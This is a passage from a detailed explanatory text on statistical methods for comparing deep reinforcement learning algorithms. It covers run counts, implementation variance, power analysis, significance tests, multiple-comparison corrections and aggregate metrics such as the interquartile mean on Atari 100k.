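The scale of the rewards also affected DDPG's results. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best, but it changes the size of the numbers the network learns from. In earlier papers, researchers had often multiplied DDPG's rewards by 0.1. On Half-Cheetah, the algorithm failed to learn at scales below 0.01, while 1 or 10 often worked well. The effect also depended on whether the network used layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside it.

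The same algorithm scored very differently in different codebases, which is perhaps the most awkward finding for anyone comparing algorithms. The table gives average returns after two million training steps, with standard errors over five runs.

| Algorithm and implementation | Half-Cheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| TRPO, original code | 1,939 ± 140 | 2,674 ± 227 |
| TRPO, rllab | 834 ± 317 | 1,303 ± 89 |
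| TRPO, OpenAI Baselines | 205 ± 256 | 2,828 ± 70 |
| DDPG, OpenAI Baselines | 4,198 ± 606 | 1,632 ± 459 |
| DDPG, rllab++ | 2,771 ± 535 | 593 ± 155 |
| DDPG, rllab | 1,573 ± 385 | 749 ± 271 |

The OpenAI Baselines version of TRPO is the worst of the three implementations on Half-Cheetah and the best on Hopper. Some of this comes from different experimental settings rather than hidden details of the code. The researchers collected 20,000 steps per update with the original code and rllab but 5,000 with Baselines, and rllab estimated future rewards with a linear function where the others used a neural network. Still, a researcher who downloads one of these packages gets all of its peculiarities together, and papers often didn't report them. Even within the study, TRPO's average on Half-Cheetah is 205 in one table and about 1,254 in another, both supposedly with default settings.

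More seeds can't solve this problem. A hundred more runs of one implementation would give a narrower interval around that implementation's score, much as the barber learned only about one day's customers from his extra simulations. Published baselines varied just as widely. The makers of rllab reported an average return of 1,914 for TRPO after 500 iterations on Half-Cheetah, whereas Henderson and colleagues obtained 3,576 with the rllab code and 1,046 with the Baselines code. A new algorithm that scored 2,500 would beat two of these results but not the 3,576.

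### What five runs could not settle

When the differences were smaller, five runs were often too few to rank the algorithms. On Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, ACKTR scored 44% higher than DDPG. The t-test gave $p = 0.33$, and the bootstrap interval for the difference ran from −81% to 112%, so DDPG could also have been much better. The researchers described ACKTR as slightly better but not significantly so.

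DDPG's bootstrap interval on Half-Cheetah ran from 3,664 to 6,574 points, which is probably too narrow. With only five scores, resampling underestimates the spread and ignores the uncertainty in that estimate. If the scores follow a bell curve, the usual t-based interval is nearly 60% wider. The two methods disagree on Hopper, where the bootstrap interval for DDPG (607 to 2,370) lies entirely below the one for PPO (2,589 to 2,847), but the t-test on the same runs gives $p = 0.07$.

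The researchers also tried to estimate power from their existing runs. They multiplied some of an algorithm's scores by 1.25, to simulate a 25% improvement, and counted how often a bootstrap comparison with the remaining scores detected the improvement. For TRPO on Hopper, the comparison always detected it. For PPO on Half-Cheetah, it found a significant improvement in 10% of simulations and a significant deterioration in 28%. The full results are in Henderson's master's thesis, *Reproducibility and Reusability in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017).

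This can happen even though the algorithm's scores had just gone up by 25%, because the published script splits the five runs into a group of two and a group of three. If the two lucky runs land in the unimproved group, they can easily outweigh that increase. Because of the split, the method estimates the power of an even smaller experiment than the one the researchers ran.

### Reporting only the best runs

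Some researchers made the problem worse by discarding their weaker runs. Henderson and colleagues list the number of runs behind the results in seven papers. One of those papers averaged only its best five runs, and another only its best two or three. Islam and colleagues add that several well-known codebases contained tools for finding the best random seed.

If scores follow a bell curve, the best five of ten runs average about 0.74 standard deviations above the true mean. With the 710-point spread used above, that is a bias of more than 500 points with no change in the algorithm. The selected runs also vary less than the full set, with a standard deviation only a little over half the true one, so their error bars are smaller. A test that compares them with five ordinary runs of the same algorithm will often show a significant improvement.

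A laboratory with the computing power for more runs can report a larger spurious lead. The best five of fifty runs, for example, average 1.7 standard deviations above the mean.

Reporting only the best run is legitimate when choosing the best run is part of the method. Someone who needs a single working controller may well train ten agents and keep the best one, and that agent's score is then the right one to report. But the rival algorithm should also get ten attempts, and the best agent should be chosen using different evaluation episodes from those used for the final score, since an agent can also come first because its episodes were lucky.

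### What the researchers recommended

Henderson and colleagues thought the most important step was to report every setting, the implementation details and the evaluation method, for the baselines as well as the new algorithm. They wanted researchers to check that a baseline reaches its originally published score before claiming to beat it. They also asked for results on a range of tasks, because the rankings changed so much from task to task. DDPG, for example, came first on Half-Cheetah and last on Hopper.

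"Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters" recommended showing an agent's behavior as well as its score. In the Swimmer task, an agent can get a return of about 130 by curling up and flailing instead of swimming. TRPO averaged 214 on this task and PPO averaged 107, but a significance test on those returns can't establish whether either agent swims.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters" recommends "many" runs with different seeds but gives no figure, suggesting power analysis as a guide. Islam and colleagues had earlier recommended more than five. Researchers in the field regularly mistook noise for progress, and in that setting the call for significance tests was reasonable.

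The recommendation left out the need to state what counts as one observation, which their own headline result shows to be essential. In the later paper's comparisons between algorithms, they did use one final score per run. Four algorithms and four tasks gave 24 pairwise comparisons, and they did not correct the p-values for the number of tests. Even if all the algorithms had been equally good, that many tests would produce about one significant difference on average.

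## DDPG tested against itself, and SAC against TD3

Henderson and colleagues got their tiny p-value from a test that counted episodes, but a test that correctly counts runs can also find a false difference. In their 2018 tutorial, Colas and colleagues compared one implementation of DDPG with itself on Half-Cheetah, at first presenting the two sets of five runs to readers as two unnamed algorithms. They scored every run by its last 100 evaluation episodes. Welch's t-test gave p = 0.031, and the 95% bootstrap interval for one set's lead over the other ran from 259 to 1,564 points, so both methods wrongly found a significant difference.

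This time the calculation was correct, and the false positive was bad luck. To find out how often this happens, the team drew two groups at random from 42 runs of DDPG, tested the difference, and repeated this about a thousand times for each group size from 2 to 21. With five runs per group, Welch's test gave a false positive slightly more than 5% of the time, and the bootstrap did so about 10% of the time.

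The bootstrap gives more because it underestimates the spread when runs are few, as in Henderson and colleagues' interval for DDPG. Its standard error is too small by a factor of $\sqrt{(n-1)/n}$. If the resampled differences roughly follow a bell curve, the bootstrap interval excludes zero whenever

$$|t| > 1.96\,\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{n}},$$

which is 1.75 for five runs per group, while an ordinary t-test requires 2.31. For two identical algorithms with bell-shaped scores, the bootstrap would then give a false positive in about 12% of experiments with five runs each, 8% with ten and 6% with twenty.

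### Planning the number of runs

The tutorial's main example compares two versions of DDPG, one with action noise and one with parameter noise. Five runs of each gave a lead of 1,382 points and p = 0.10. The lower end of the bootstrap interval is printed as 795, but the reported standard deviations imply about 75, so 795 is probably a misprint. With ten runs of each, the printed p-value is 0.0037, but the reported means and standard deviations give about 0.011, which is still significant.

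Colas and colleagues chose ten runs by a power analysis. They treated the five-run experiment as a pilot and calculated the probability $\beta$ of missing a true difference $\Delta$:

$$\beta = F_\nu\!\left(t_\alpha - \frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{(s_1^2+s_2^2)/n}}\right).$$

Here $F_\nu$ is the cumulative probability of the t-distribution with $\nu$ degrees of freedom, and $t_\alpha$ is the value that $t$ must exceed to be significant. They set $\Delta$ to the observed 1,382 points and raised $n$ until $\beta$ fell below 0.2, which gave ten runs for a one-sided test. Their p-value of 0.10 came from a two-sided test, which would need about 13 runs to meet the same target for $\beta$.

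The weak step is setting $\Delta$ to the observed difference. The fraction in the formula then equals the observed $t$, so for the pilot's own five runs the calculation adds nothing to the p-value. The observed $t$ was 1.85 and the one-sided threshold about 1.88, so $\beta$ had to be close to one half, and the tutorial's figure is 0.51. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to evaluating AI systems that write software, rejects power calculated after the fact because a small observed effect always gives low power and a large one high power.

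The calculation is hardly better for planning the next experiment. The pilot's 95% interval for the lead ran from −360 to 3,130 points. A two-sided test would need about 7 runs of each variant if the true lead were 2,000 points, but nearly 90 if it were 500. The pilot can't distinguish between these cases, and a team is more likely to follow up a pilot that happened to exaggerate the lead.

Statisticians in other fields have warned about this for decades. Gelman, Krefman and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation*, give the example of a medical pilot with 100 patients per group, in which 94% survive with the treatment and 90% without it. The estimated benefit is 4 percentage points, with a standard error of 4 points. If the true benefit is 1 point, a researcher who plans around the estimate will recruit a sixteenth of the patients required.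 *Reproducibility and Statistical Methodology* (2026) quotes similar advice from a US government health institute, which considers effect sizes from pilots too unstable for power calculations.

A pilot is a more reasonable source for the standard deviation, but five runs are too few for that too. In the tutorial's example, a researcher's pilot underestimates both standard deviations by 40%, so the researcher plans 7 runs when 17 are needed. If scores are normally distributed, a five-run pilot underestimates a single algorithm's standard deviation by at least that much about one time in six. The combined estimate for two algorithms is that low about one time in 17. The 7-run experiment would detect the difference a little less than half the time.

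Overestimating the variance also matters, because the required number of runs is proportional to it. A 95% interval for the true variance extends from 0.36 to 8.3 times the estimate after a pilot of five runs, and from 0.58 to 2.1 times after twenty.

Colas and colleagues therefore recommend at least 20 runs in the pilot, and then more runs in the experiment than the power analysis indicates. This is sound advice, but it would change most of the original plan. In their own example, a 20-run pilot would have been twice as large as the experiment it was meant to size.

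### How many runs separate SAC from TD3

The following year, the same team published a much larger study, *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2019). They trained two successors of DDPG 192 times each on Half-Cheetah, for two million steps per run. The first, soft actor-critic (SAC), rewards the agent for keeping its actions varied as well as for its score. The second, twin-delayed DDPG (TD3), trains two networks to predict future rewards and uses the lower prediction. The team released the learning curves of all 384 runs.

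SAC outscored TD3 by an average of 0.93 standard deviations. Given the reported standard deviations of 1,313 points for SAC and 1,508 for TD3, that is a lead of about 1,300 points, with a 95% interval from roughly 1,030 to 1,600. If the scores were normally distributed, a random SAC run would beat a random TD3 run about three times in four.

With so many runs available, the team could draw small samples from them and count how often a test detected the difference. The study's text gives 10 to 15 runs of each algorithm as the number needed for 80% power with tests on means, and 15 to 20 with tests on medians. The column headings in the table behind these figures are probably swapped, which would reverse the two ranges. The columns labelled as the t-test and Welch's test show zero power with two runs, as only the rank-based tests do in the study's other tables. With the headings switched back,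 Welch's test has 64% power with 10 runs, 78% with 15 and 84% with 20. This is consistent with the sample-size formula, which gives $15.68/0.93^2 \approx 18$ runs for 80% power.

On the same reading, if experiments used five runs of each algorithm, Welch's test would find a significant difference between SAC and TD3 in about 30% of them, and TD3 would have the higher average in about 7% of them. A researcher who picked the algorithm with the higher average would therefore usually pick the better one, but could not tell from five runs whether its lead reflected a real difference or luck.

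The study also measured power on artificial scores, and the table gives the results for Welch's test on two bell curves with equal spread. Colas and colleagues stopped adding runs once power was close to 100%, so the entries above 99% come from the theoretical formula.

| True difference, in standard deviations | 5 runs each | 20 runs each | 100 runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9% | 34% | 94% |
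| 1.0 | 27% | 86% | over 99% |
| 2.0 | 77% | over 99% | over 99% |

Colas and colleagues used such tables to recommend about 100 runs to detect a difference of half a standard deviation, 20 for one standard deviation, and 5 to 10 for two. About 64 runs are enough for half a standard deviation, but they tested no sample size between 50 runs, which gave 69% power, and 100.

The first column shows that with five agents per algorithm, few experiments detect a true difference of half a standard deviation, and those that do overestimate it by a factor of about three.

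### Which tests give too many false positives

Welch's test assumes roughly bell-shaped scores, but the scores of learning agents often have two peaks or a long tail. Many textbooks recommend rank-based tests in such cases. The most common is the Mann–Whitney test, which ranks the scores from both algorithms together and checks whether one algorithm's scores tend to rank higher.

To compare the tests, Colas and colleagues drew scores from three artificial distributions: a bell curve, a distribution with two equal peaks, and a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of high scores. They shifted the distributions so that both algorithms had the same mean or, for the rank-based tests, the same median, which made every significant result a false positive. In some comparisons, they also doubled one algorithm's standard deviation.

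| Scores of the two algorithms | Welch's test | Mann–Whitney test |
|---|---|---|
| Both bell-shaped, equal spread | about 5% | about 5% or less |
| Both two-peaked, one with twice the spread | about 5%, slightly more below ten runs | over 10% with any number of runs |
| Both skewed, one with twice the spread | about 7%, even with 50 runs | 5% or less above ten runs |
| One bell-shaped, one skewed, equal spread | somewhat above 5% | very high, and rising with more runs |
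| One bell-shaped, one skewed with twice the spread | about 10%, even with many runs | very high, and rising with more runs |

Welch's test does worst when the two distributions are skewed to different degrees. If both are equally skewed and equally wide, the skew cancels when the test subtracts one average from the other.

The rise in the last two rows looks odd, since more data usually makes a test more accurate. The study attributes it to the growing number of scores in the long tail, all of which rank above the other algorithm's scores. But the share of scores in the tail stays the same, so this can't be the whole explanation. *t-tests, non-parametric tests, and large studies* (Fagerland, 2012) gives a better one. The null hypothesis of the Mann–Whitney test is that a random score from one group has a 50% chance of exceeding a random score from the other. When two distributions have the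 same shape and spread, this is equivalent to equal medians. When the shapes differ, the medians can be equal while the chance is 56%. The null hypothesis is then false, and the test detects this real difference more reliably as the sample grows.

The numbers make this clear. With $n$ scores per group, the standard error of the estimated chance is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2n+1}{12n^2}},$$

or 13 percentage points for ten scores and 1.3 points for a thousand. An excess of 6 points disappears in the noise in the first case and is unmistakable in the second. Fagerland simulated such a pair of skewed distributions, with equal means, equal medians and standard deviations that differed by 10%. With 1,000 observations per group, the Mann–Whitney test was significant in 99% of experiments and Welch's test in 5.1%. White and colleagues' objection therefore applies to differences in shape as well. With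 enough runs, a rank-based test will find a significant difference between two algorithms whose average scores are identical.

The second row of the table has a different cause. When two symmetric distributions have the same center, a run from one has exactly a 50% chance of scoring higher than a run from the other, even if their spreads differ. So the null hypothesis is true, but the test's standard error is wrong, and adding runs neither helps nor hurts.

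Suppose algorithm A scores close to 1,000 in every run, while B scores about 1,100 in nine runs out of ten and 100 in the tenth. Their means are equal, but B wins 90% of the pairings, so a Mann–Whitney test will favor B. Someone who can train several agents and discard the failures may also prefer B. The failures may matter far more to someone who has to deploy whatever agent the first run produces.

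Welch's test can also give a false positive here. About 35% of the time, ten runs of B contain no failure, and B then looks reliably better by 100 points. With thirty runs, this happens only about 4% of the time. None of the artificial distributions in the study had such rare failures, so its favorable results for Welch's test don't cover them. Because deep Q-learning had rare failures on PuddleWorld, Patterson and colleagues needed roughly 20 runs for accurate bootstrap intervals and 30 for an accurate mean.

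Researchers still choose the Mann–Whitney test for the traditional reason. *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (2026), which compares ways for a learning agent to use expert advice, ran 50 to 100 seeds per method and uses the test because some seeds crash early and some score distributions have several peaks. Under those conditions the distributions are likely to differ in shape between methods, and with 100 seeds the test has ample power to detect that. The study reports interquartile means (the mean of the middle half of the scores) with significance markers from the Mann–Whitney test, so a marker could reflect a difference in shape even where the interquartile means are equal.

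### Permutation tests and the bootstrap

Colas and colleagues advise against permutation tests with fewer than ten runs, because theirs gave too many false positives. They probably made a counting error. With two runs of each algorithm, the smallest possible p-value is 2/6, so a correct test can never be significant at 0.05. Theirs was significant in about 30% of experiments with two runs of each algorithm and a true difference of half a standard deviation. This could happen if the program counted only divisions of the runs that gave a strictly larger difference than the observed one, which leaves out the observed division itself. A correctly counted permutation test gives at most 5% false positives when the two algorithms are identical, however few runs there are, although with three or fewer runs of each it can't detect any difference.

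Researchers disagree about when to use the bootstrap. The 2018 tutorial advised against it with fewer than 20 runs, and the 2019 study raised that minimum to 50. Patterson and colleagues recommend it as the default for most comparisons. They suggest switching to intervals based on the t-distribution, which are usually more precise, only after checking that the scores are roughly bell-shaped. For bell-shaped scores, the bootstrap roughly doubles the false positive rate with five runs, but the choice makes little difference with 30 or more. Five scores are also too few to check their shape. Welch's test is the better choice with five runs, though it doesn't protect against failures that those runs happened to miss.

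Making fewer assumptions requires more runs. Patterson and colleagues also tried an interval that assumes only that scores lie between known limits. It took as many as 1,000 runs to distinguish deep Q-learning from a rival on PuddleWorld, compared with 30 for the bootstrap.

Colas and colleagues reject the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which Henderson and colleagues had recommended. It checks whether two sets of scores come from the same distribution, so a significant result can mean only that one algorithm's scores vary more than the other's, and it doesn't show which algorithm performs better.

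Welch's test still produces too many false positives, so they suggest lowering the threshold, for instance to 0.01, to keep the actual rate below 5%. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* treats the measured rates as a warning from one set of experiments, not as a general ranking of tests. That seems right, given how much the rates depend on the shape of the score distribution.

### Correcting for many comparisons

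Papers usually make more than one comparison. If all the null hypotheses are true and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 0.05 threshold is $1 - 0.95^m$ for $m$ tests. This chance is 23% for five tests and 71% for the 24 comparisons that Henderson and colleagues made. Colas and colleagues describe the growth as linear, which is a good approximation only when there are few tests.

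They recommend the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests to keep the chance of any false positive below 5%. By the sample-size formula, keeping 80% power then takes about 50% more runs for five comparisons and about twice as many for 24. Patterson and colleagues suggest making fewer comparisons instead. For example, someone who proposes a new way to store past experience can add it to two existing algorithms and compare each with its original version, and doesn't need to rank all four against each other.

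Many researchers now use Holm's method, which also limits the chance of any false positive but detects at least as many differences as Bonferroni. It sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on, and stops at the first one above its threshold. *Reflective Prompted Policy Optimization* (2026), in which a language model revises an agent's policy, applies Holm's method to Welch tests in ten environments, with ten runs per method. For a difference of one standard deviation, ten runs give about 55% power without correction and about 21% at Holm's strictest threshold, 0.005.

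Sometimes a correction for multiple tests makes a significant result impossible. *Silent Reward and Environment Defects in EV Charging Simulation Benchmarks* (2026) compares agents that control electric car charging, using seven paired seeds and 24 tests. Its test ranks the seven differences and considers all $2^7 = 128$ ways of assigning them plus and minus signs, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is $2/128 \approx 0.016$. Holm's correction requires the smallest of the 24 p-values to be at most $0.05/24 \approx 0.002$. No result could have met that threshold with fewer than ten seeds, even if one agent had won on every seed in every test. The researchers chose the number of seeds to fit their computing budget and acknowledged that it limited the test, which at least warns readers not to conclude that the agents perform equally because no difference was significant.

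Researchers also have to decide which tests to correct together. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of language models trained with random rewards, ran 290 tests, corrected them within seven groups, and then reported a second correction over all 290. According to the paper, neither correction covers the researchers' earlier choices about which hypotheses and procedures to test.

A researcher may want to compare two algorithms at every evaluation during training. For this, Colas and colleagues' 2019 study proposes testing the difference at 100 points along the learning curve and declaring one algorithm better only if more than 50 of the tests are significant. With a threshold of 0.025 per test, identical algorithms would produce 2.5 false positives on average, so they can exceed 50 in at most 5% of experiments, however strongly the tests are correlated. Each test must also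 count runs as its data points, which Islam and colleagues' script did not do.

### Choosing a difference worth detecting

Colas and colleagues are right that tests are useful when there are few runs, because Welch's test prevents most of the false claims that come from comparing averages alone. White and colleagues' objection hardly applies here, because five runs are too few to detect a trivial difference.

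Power analysis gives the experimenter a reason to stop at a particular number of runs, but whether this answers the objection for larger experiments too depends on the difference the experiment is designed to detect. If a researcher decides that a difference of less than half a standard deviation doesn't matter, and therefore trains each algorithm 64 times, a true difference of a twentieth of a standard deviation would be significant only about 6% of the time, barely more often than if there were no difference. With 8,000 runs, as in the reef model, it would be significant almost 90% of the time.

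If the researcher takes the target from a pilot, as in the tutorial, and the pilot shows a lead of a tenth of a standard deviation, the formula gives about 1,570 runs of each algorithm. If the lead is real, it will probably turn out significant in the experiment, even though it is too small to matter. Used this way, power analysis makes small differences significant, which is what White and colleagues object to. The tutorial describes a missed difference as "missing the opportunity to publish an article", and by that standard any difference is worth detecting.

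A better comparison would start from the improvement that would justify changing algorithms. A reader could do this with the tutorial's graph of error rates, which covers improvements from 10% to 100% of the first variant's average score. Detecting an improvement of 10%, or 352 points, with 80% power in a two-sided test would take about 176 runs of each DDPG variant. Detecting an improvement of 20% would take about 45.

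Some recent work chooses the difference to detect independently of the observed lead. *What Broke & Why* starts from gains of 5, 3 or 2 percentage points. *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) found no significant difference between its method and four baselines with five seeds. It then estimated by simulation that a Mann–Whitney test would detect a 1.5-fold difference in their worst-case results 33% of the time with five seeds, 69% with ten and 84% with fifteen. A test with fifteen seeds then found a significant difference from every baseline. The simulation drew its noise from the original five seeds, so it probably overestimated the power somewhat, for the same reason that the bootstrap gives too many false positives. Looking at five seeds before running more also affects the error rate.

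Even with a well-chosen target, a significant result doesn't show that the true difference is as large as the target. In an experiment with 80% power to detect the target, an observed difference is significant once it reaches $1.96/2.8$, or 70%, of the target. The 95% interval for the true difference then extends from zero to 1.4 times the target, so the improvement could be worthless or larger than the target.

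## Five algorithms on Atari 100k with 100 runs each

Colas and colleagues compared algorithms on a single simulated robot, but researchers more often use a suite of tasks and condense the results into one number per algorithm. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) tested how reliable such numbers are in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. They used Atari 100k, which gives an algorithm only 100,000 steps of practice, or two to three hours of play, on each of 26 video games. Earlier papers mostly used three or five runs per game, and occasionally ten or twenty.

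The five algorithms all build on Rainbow, an improved version of deep Q-learning. DER and OTR are versions of Rainbow adjusted to learn from little data. DrQ trains on randomly shifted copies of the screen image. CURL also learns to match altered copies of the same image, and SPR learns to predict its own later internal representations. The team trained each algorithm 100 times on every game and scored each agent over 100 evaluation episodes. With a sixth algorithm (DrQ with more standard exploration settings) and some extra runs of DER, this came to 18,200 runs and 2,400 to 3,600 days of computing on graphics processors. The team then drew small sets of runs at random from the 100, with replacement, to see what a paper with 3, 5 or 20 runs might have reported.

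### Medians from a handful of runs

Atari games have very different scoring scales, so researchers first convert each result into a human-normalised score:

$$x = \frac{\text{agent's score} - \text{random player's score}}{\text{human's score} - \text{random player's score}}.$$

A normalized score of 0 matches random play, and a score of 1 matches a human player. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) identifies this player as the game tester hired for an early study of deep Q-learning. Papers on Atari 100k usually averaged the runs for each game and reported the median of the 26 averages, because one or two games with huge scores can dominate a mean across games.

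Some published medians were far above, and others far below, the median that the same algorithm would get on average with the same number of runs. OTR scored higher than DER in the published results, but the 100 runs suggest that DER may be better. Agarwal and colleagues needed 50 to 100 runs per game before the median stabilized, more than the 20 or 30 that experimenters often assume are enough.

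The sample median is also biased, meaning it is wrong on average as well as noisy. In a made-up example with three games, an algorithm always scores 0 on the first and 0.5 on the second, and scores 0.1 or 0.7 with equal probability on the third. The true averages are 0, 0.5 and 0.4, so the true median is 0.4. With one run per game, a bad run on the third game gives a median of 0.1, but a good run gives only 0.5, because the second game then becomes the middle one. The observed median therefore averages 0.3. More runs shrink the bias, but on Atari 100k it was still large with five runs. SPR's expected median differed by 0.03 between 5 and 100 runs, about 36% of SPR's lead over DrQ. The size and even the direction of the bias varied between algorithms, so it doesn't cancel in a comparison.

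To find out how many runs a comparison of medians needs, the team compared SPR with a copy of itself whose scores they had raised by a fixed percentage. Detecting a 25% improvement took about 25 runs per game, and detecting a 10% improvement took about 100. When they left the scores alone, two sets of 100 runs of SPR could still differ by 20%.

Differences in scoring method mattered even more. CURL's published score was the best of ten evaluations during training, whereas DER's came from the end of training. When the team scored DER the same way as CURL, its score was far above CURL's published one. For another algorithm, SUNRISE, the published results used the best of eight configurations, chosen separately for each game, with three runs each. The team imitated this with DER and a dummy setting that changed nothing, and much of SUNRISE's claimed lead over DER disappeared. This is expected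 because, if scores follow a bell curve, the best of eight three-run averages lies about 0.8 standard deviations above the true mean. Neither more runs nor a confidence interval computed from the selected scores can correct such a comparison.

### Six measures on one small table

Agarwal and colleagues proposed replacing the bare median with several other measures, and released Google Research's *rliable* library to calculate them. The invented human-normalised scores below, for two algorithms with two runs on each of four games, illustrate these measures.

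| Game | Algorithm A | Algorithm B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0, 0.4 | 0.1, 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.2, 0.6 | 0.5, 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.5, 0.9 | 0.8, 1.0 |
| 4 | 4.0, 5.4 | 2.0, 2.4 |

A has a higher mean than B (1.5 against 1.0), entirely because of game 4, but B has a higher median of the game averages (0.75 against 0.55).

The interquartile mean (IQM) pools all the scores of one algorithm, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. For A's eight scores, discarding the two lowest (0.0 and 0.2) and the two highest (4.0 and 5.4) gives an IQM of $(0.4+0.5+0.6+0.9)/4 = 0.6$. B's IQM is 0.75. Extreme scores affect the IQM almost as little as they affect the median, but the IQM uses half the data. The median depends on only one or two games, so an algorithm could score zero on nearly half the games without changing its median. In the Atari experiment, SPR's expected IQM differed by only 0.006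 between 3 and 100 runs, while its expected median differed by about 0.05.

A performance profile is a curve that shows, for every score $\tau$, the share of runs above it:

$$\hat{F}(\tau) = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[x_{m,n} > \tau],$$

where $M$ is the number of games, $N$ the number of runs per game, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. At $\tau = 0.65$, A has three of its eight runs above the line and B has five. At $\tau = 3$, A has two and B has none. The curves cross, so neither algorithm is better at every level, and any single number that ranks them has to weigh A's strength on game 4 against B's lead elsewhere.

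The optimality gap is the average shortfall below a target $\gamma$, usually 1:

$$\frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\max(0,\ \gamma - x_{m,n}).$$

It is about 0.43 for A and 0.30 for B, and lower is better. Scores above the target count as exactly on target, so A gains nothing extra from scoring five times as high as the human.

The probability of improvement is the share of pairings that B wins when every run of B is compared with every run of A on the same game, averaged over the games. A tie counts as half a win. B wins three of the four pairings on each of the first three games and none on the last, so its probability of improvement over A is 56%. The share for each game is the Mann–Whitney statistic, which ignores the size of a win.

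The last tool, the stratified bootstrap, puts an interval around any of these numbers. It works like the ordinary bootstrap, except that it resamples the runs of each game separately, so every game keeps its two runs. For example, A's 0.0 and 0.4 on game 1 might become 0.4 and 0.4. The program then calculates the IQM of the whole resampled table. Because the original table is small, the program can go through every possible resample, which gives intervals of 0.40 to 0.75 for A, 0.65 to 0.85 for B, and −0.05 to 0.40 for B's lead over A. These intervals are much too narrow with only two runs per game, but the steps are the same with ten.

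### What the interquartile mean throws away

On game 4, A has more than twice B's score, but this lead doesn't affect the IQM because both of A's runs there fall in the discarded quarter. Lim, Sha and colleagues (2025) object in *Performance Asymmetry in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that the same thing happens on the real benchmark. Scores differ far more between games than between runs of one game, so the IQM mostly removes whole games rather than stray runs.

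They averaged the Atari 100k scores of four agents that learn a model of each game. The averages range from 0.014 on Seaquest to 6.35 on Boxing. Their mean over the 26 games is 1.10, slightly above the human score, but Boxing and Krull account for 41% of the total. The median is 0.67. The IQM of these 26 averages is about 0.64. It completely discards the six lowest and six highest games, so a tenfold improvement on Seaquest would leave it unchanged.

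This can hide a large imbalance between games. DIAMOND, one of the agents Lim and colleagues studied, had the highest mean score (1.46). But it scored 21 times as much on the 13 games where such agents do well as on the other 13, where it was the worst of the agents compared. Lim and colleagues propose averaging each half separately and taking the harmonic mean of the two averages, which is low if either average is low. For the four-agent averages above, this gives 0.34. The measure is partly arbitrary, because the split depends on how four existing agents happened to perform. They also introduced it together with an algorithm that scores highest on it. Their criticism of the IQM is still sound, and a table of per-game scores would show the same imbalance without a new formula.

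Discarding the lowest quarter can also hide failed runs. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained PPO 100 times on each of 59 robot-control tasks. On one task, swinging up a pendulum, 30 of the 100 runs failed. An IQM for that task alone would discard 25 of those failures. Tanaka and Mahmood warn readers not to mistake an interval around the IQM for the spread between runs, and suggest reporting the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of runs on each task.

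### Atari, Procgen and the Control Suite again

Agarwal and colleagues applied their measures to published results on three other benchmarks, using individual runs that the original researchers supplied or had already released. On the full Atari benchmark, agents train for 200 million frames per game, and most algorithms had five runs on each of 55 games. Munchausen-IQN had a higher reported median than Rainbow, but the intervals for the two overlapped heavily. The intervals also overlapped heavily for C51, supposedly a major advance on deep Q-learning, and deep Q-learning with a newer optimiser. Two algorithms scored over 50 on James Bond, which alone adds about 0.9 to their mean over the 55 games.

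The ranking also depended on the measure. IQN, another relative of deep Q-learning, had more runs than Rainbow above twice the human score and fewer below that level. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) found that the order of the two also changed when scores counted all of training instead of only the last tenth.

Nine algorithms had published results on six simulated-robot tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. Eight of them had been reported to beat at least one of the others, but most did not consistently rank above the algorithms they had supposedly beaten. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that many of the improvements were spurious. But overlapping intervals show only that the experiments were too small to confirm the improvements, some of which may still be real.

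On Procgen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels, Agarwal and colleagues calculated the probability of improvement for each claim that one algorithm beats another. Several came out between 50% and 70%, and one between 40% and 50%. The team treats these figures as showing how likely each improvement is, which is easy to misread. A probability of improvement of 60% means that a random run of the new algorithm beats a random run of the old one on a random game 60% of the time. The new algorithm could still be almost certain to be better on average. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread, 60% corresponds to a difference of about 0.36 standard deviations and 70% to about 0.74. SAC's lead over TD3, which is clearly real after 384 runs, corresponds to about 75%.

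### Intervals in place of significance tests

Henderson and colleagues wanted more significance tests, and Colas and colleagues worked out how to do them properly, but Agarwal and colleagues advised researchers to avoid them. They object that a test gives a yes-or-no answer to a question of degree, and that people misread both answers. For instance, SPR's lead over DER was not significant with 5 to 15 runs, but more runs confirmed it. They add that with enough data, "any trivial effect can be statistically significant". White and colleagues' first objection is almost identically worded.

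However, a confidence interval contains a significance test. Suppose the observed difference is $\hat{d}$ and its standard error is $\text{SE}$. The 95% interval is $\hat{d} \pm c\,\text{SE}$, where $c$ is the test's critical value. It excludes zero exactly when

$$\frac{|\hat{d}|}{\text{SE}} > c,$$

which is also the condition for significance at the 0.05 threshold. The bootstrap has a matching test too. In the small table, about 8% of the resampled differences between B and A are zero or negative, and doubling that share gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.17, consistent with an interval that includes zero. Agarwal and colleagues rely on this equivalence themselves. An appendix explains that a probability of improvement above 50% is statistically significant if its interval excludes 50%.

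Intervals therefore don't address White and colleagues' objection if readers only check whether an interval includes zero. Intervals can also narrow around the wrong quantity, as in the barber's simulations. Their advantage is showing the size of the difference.

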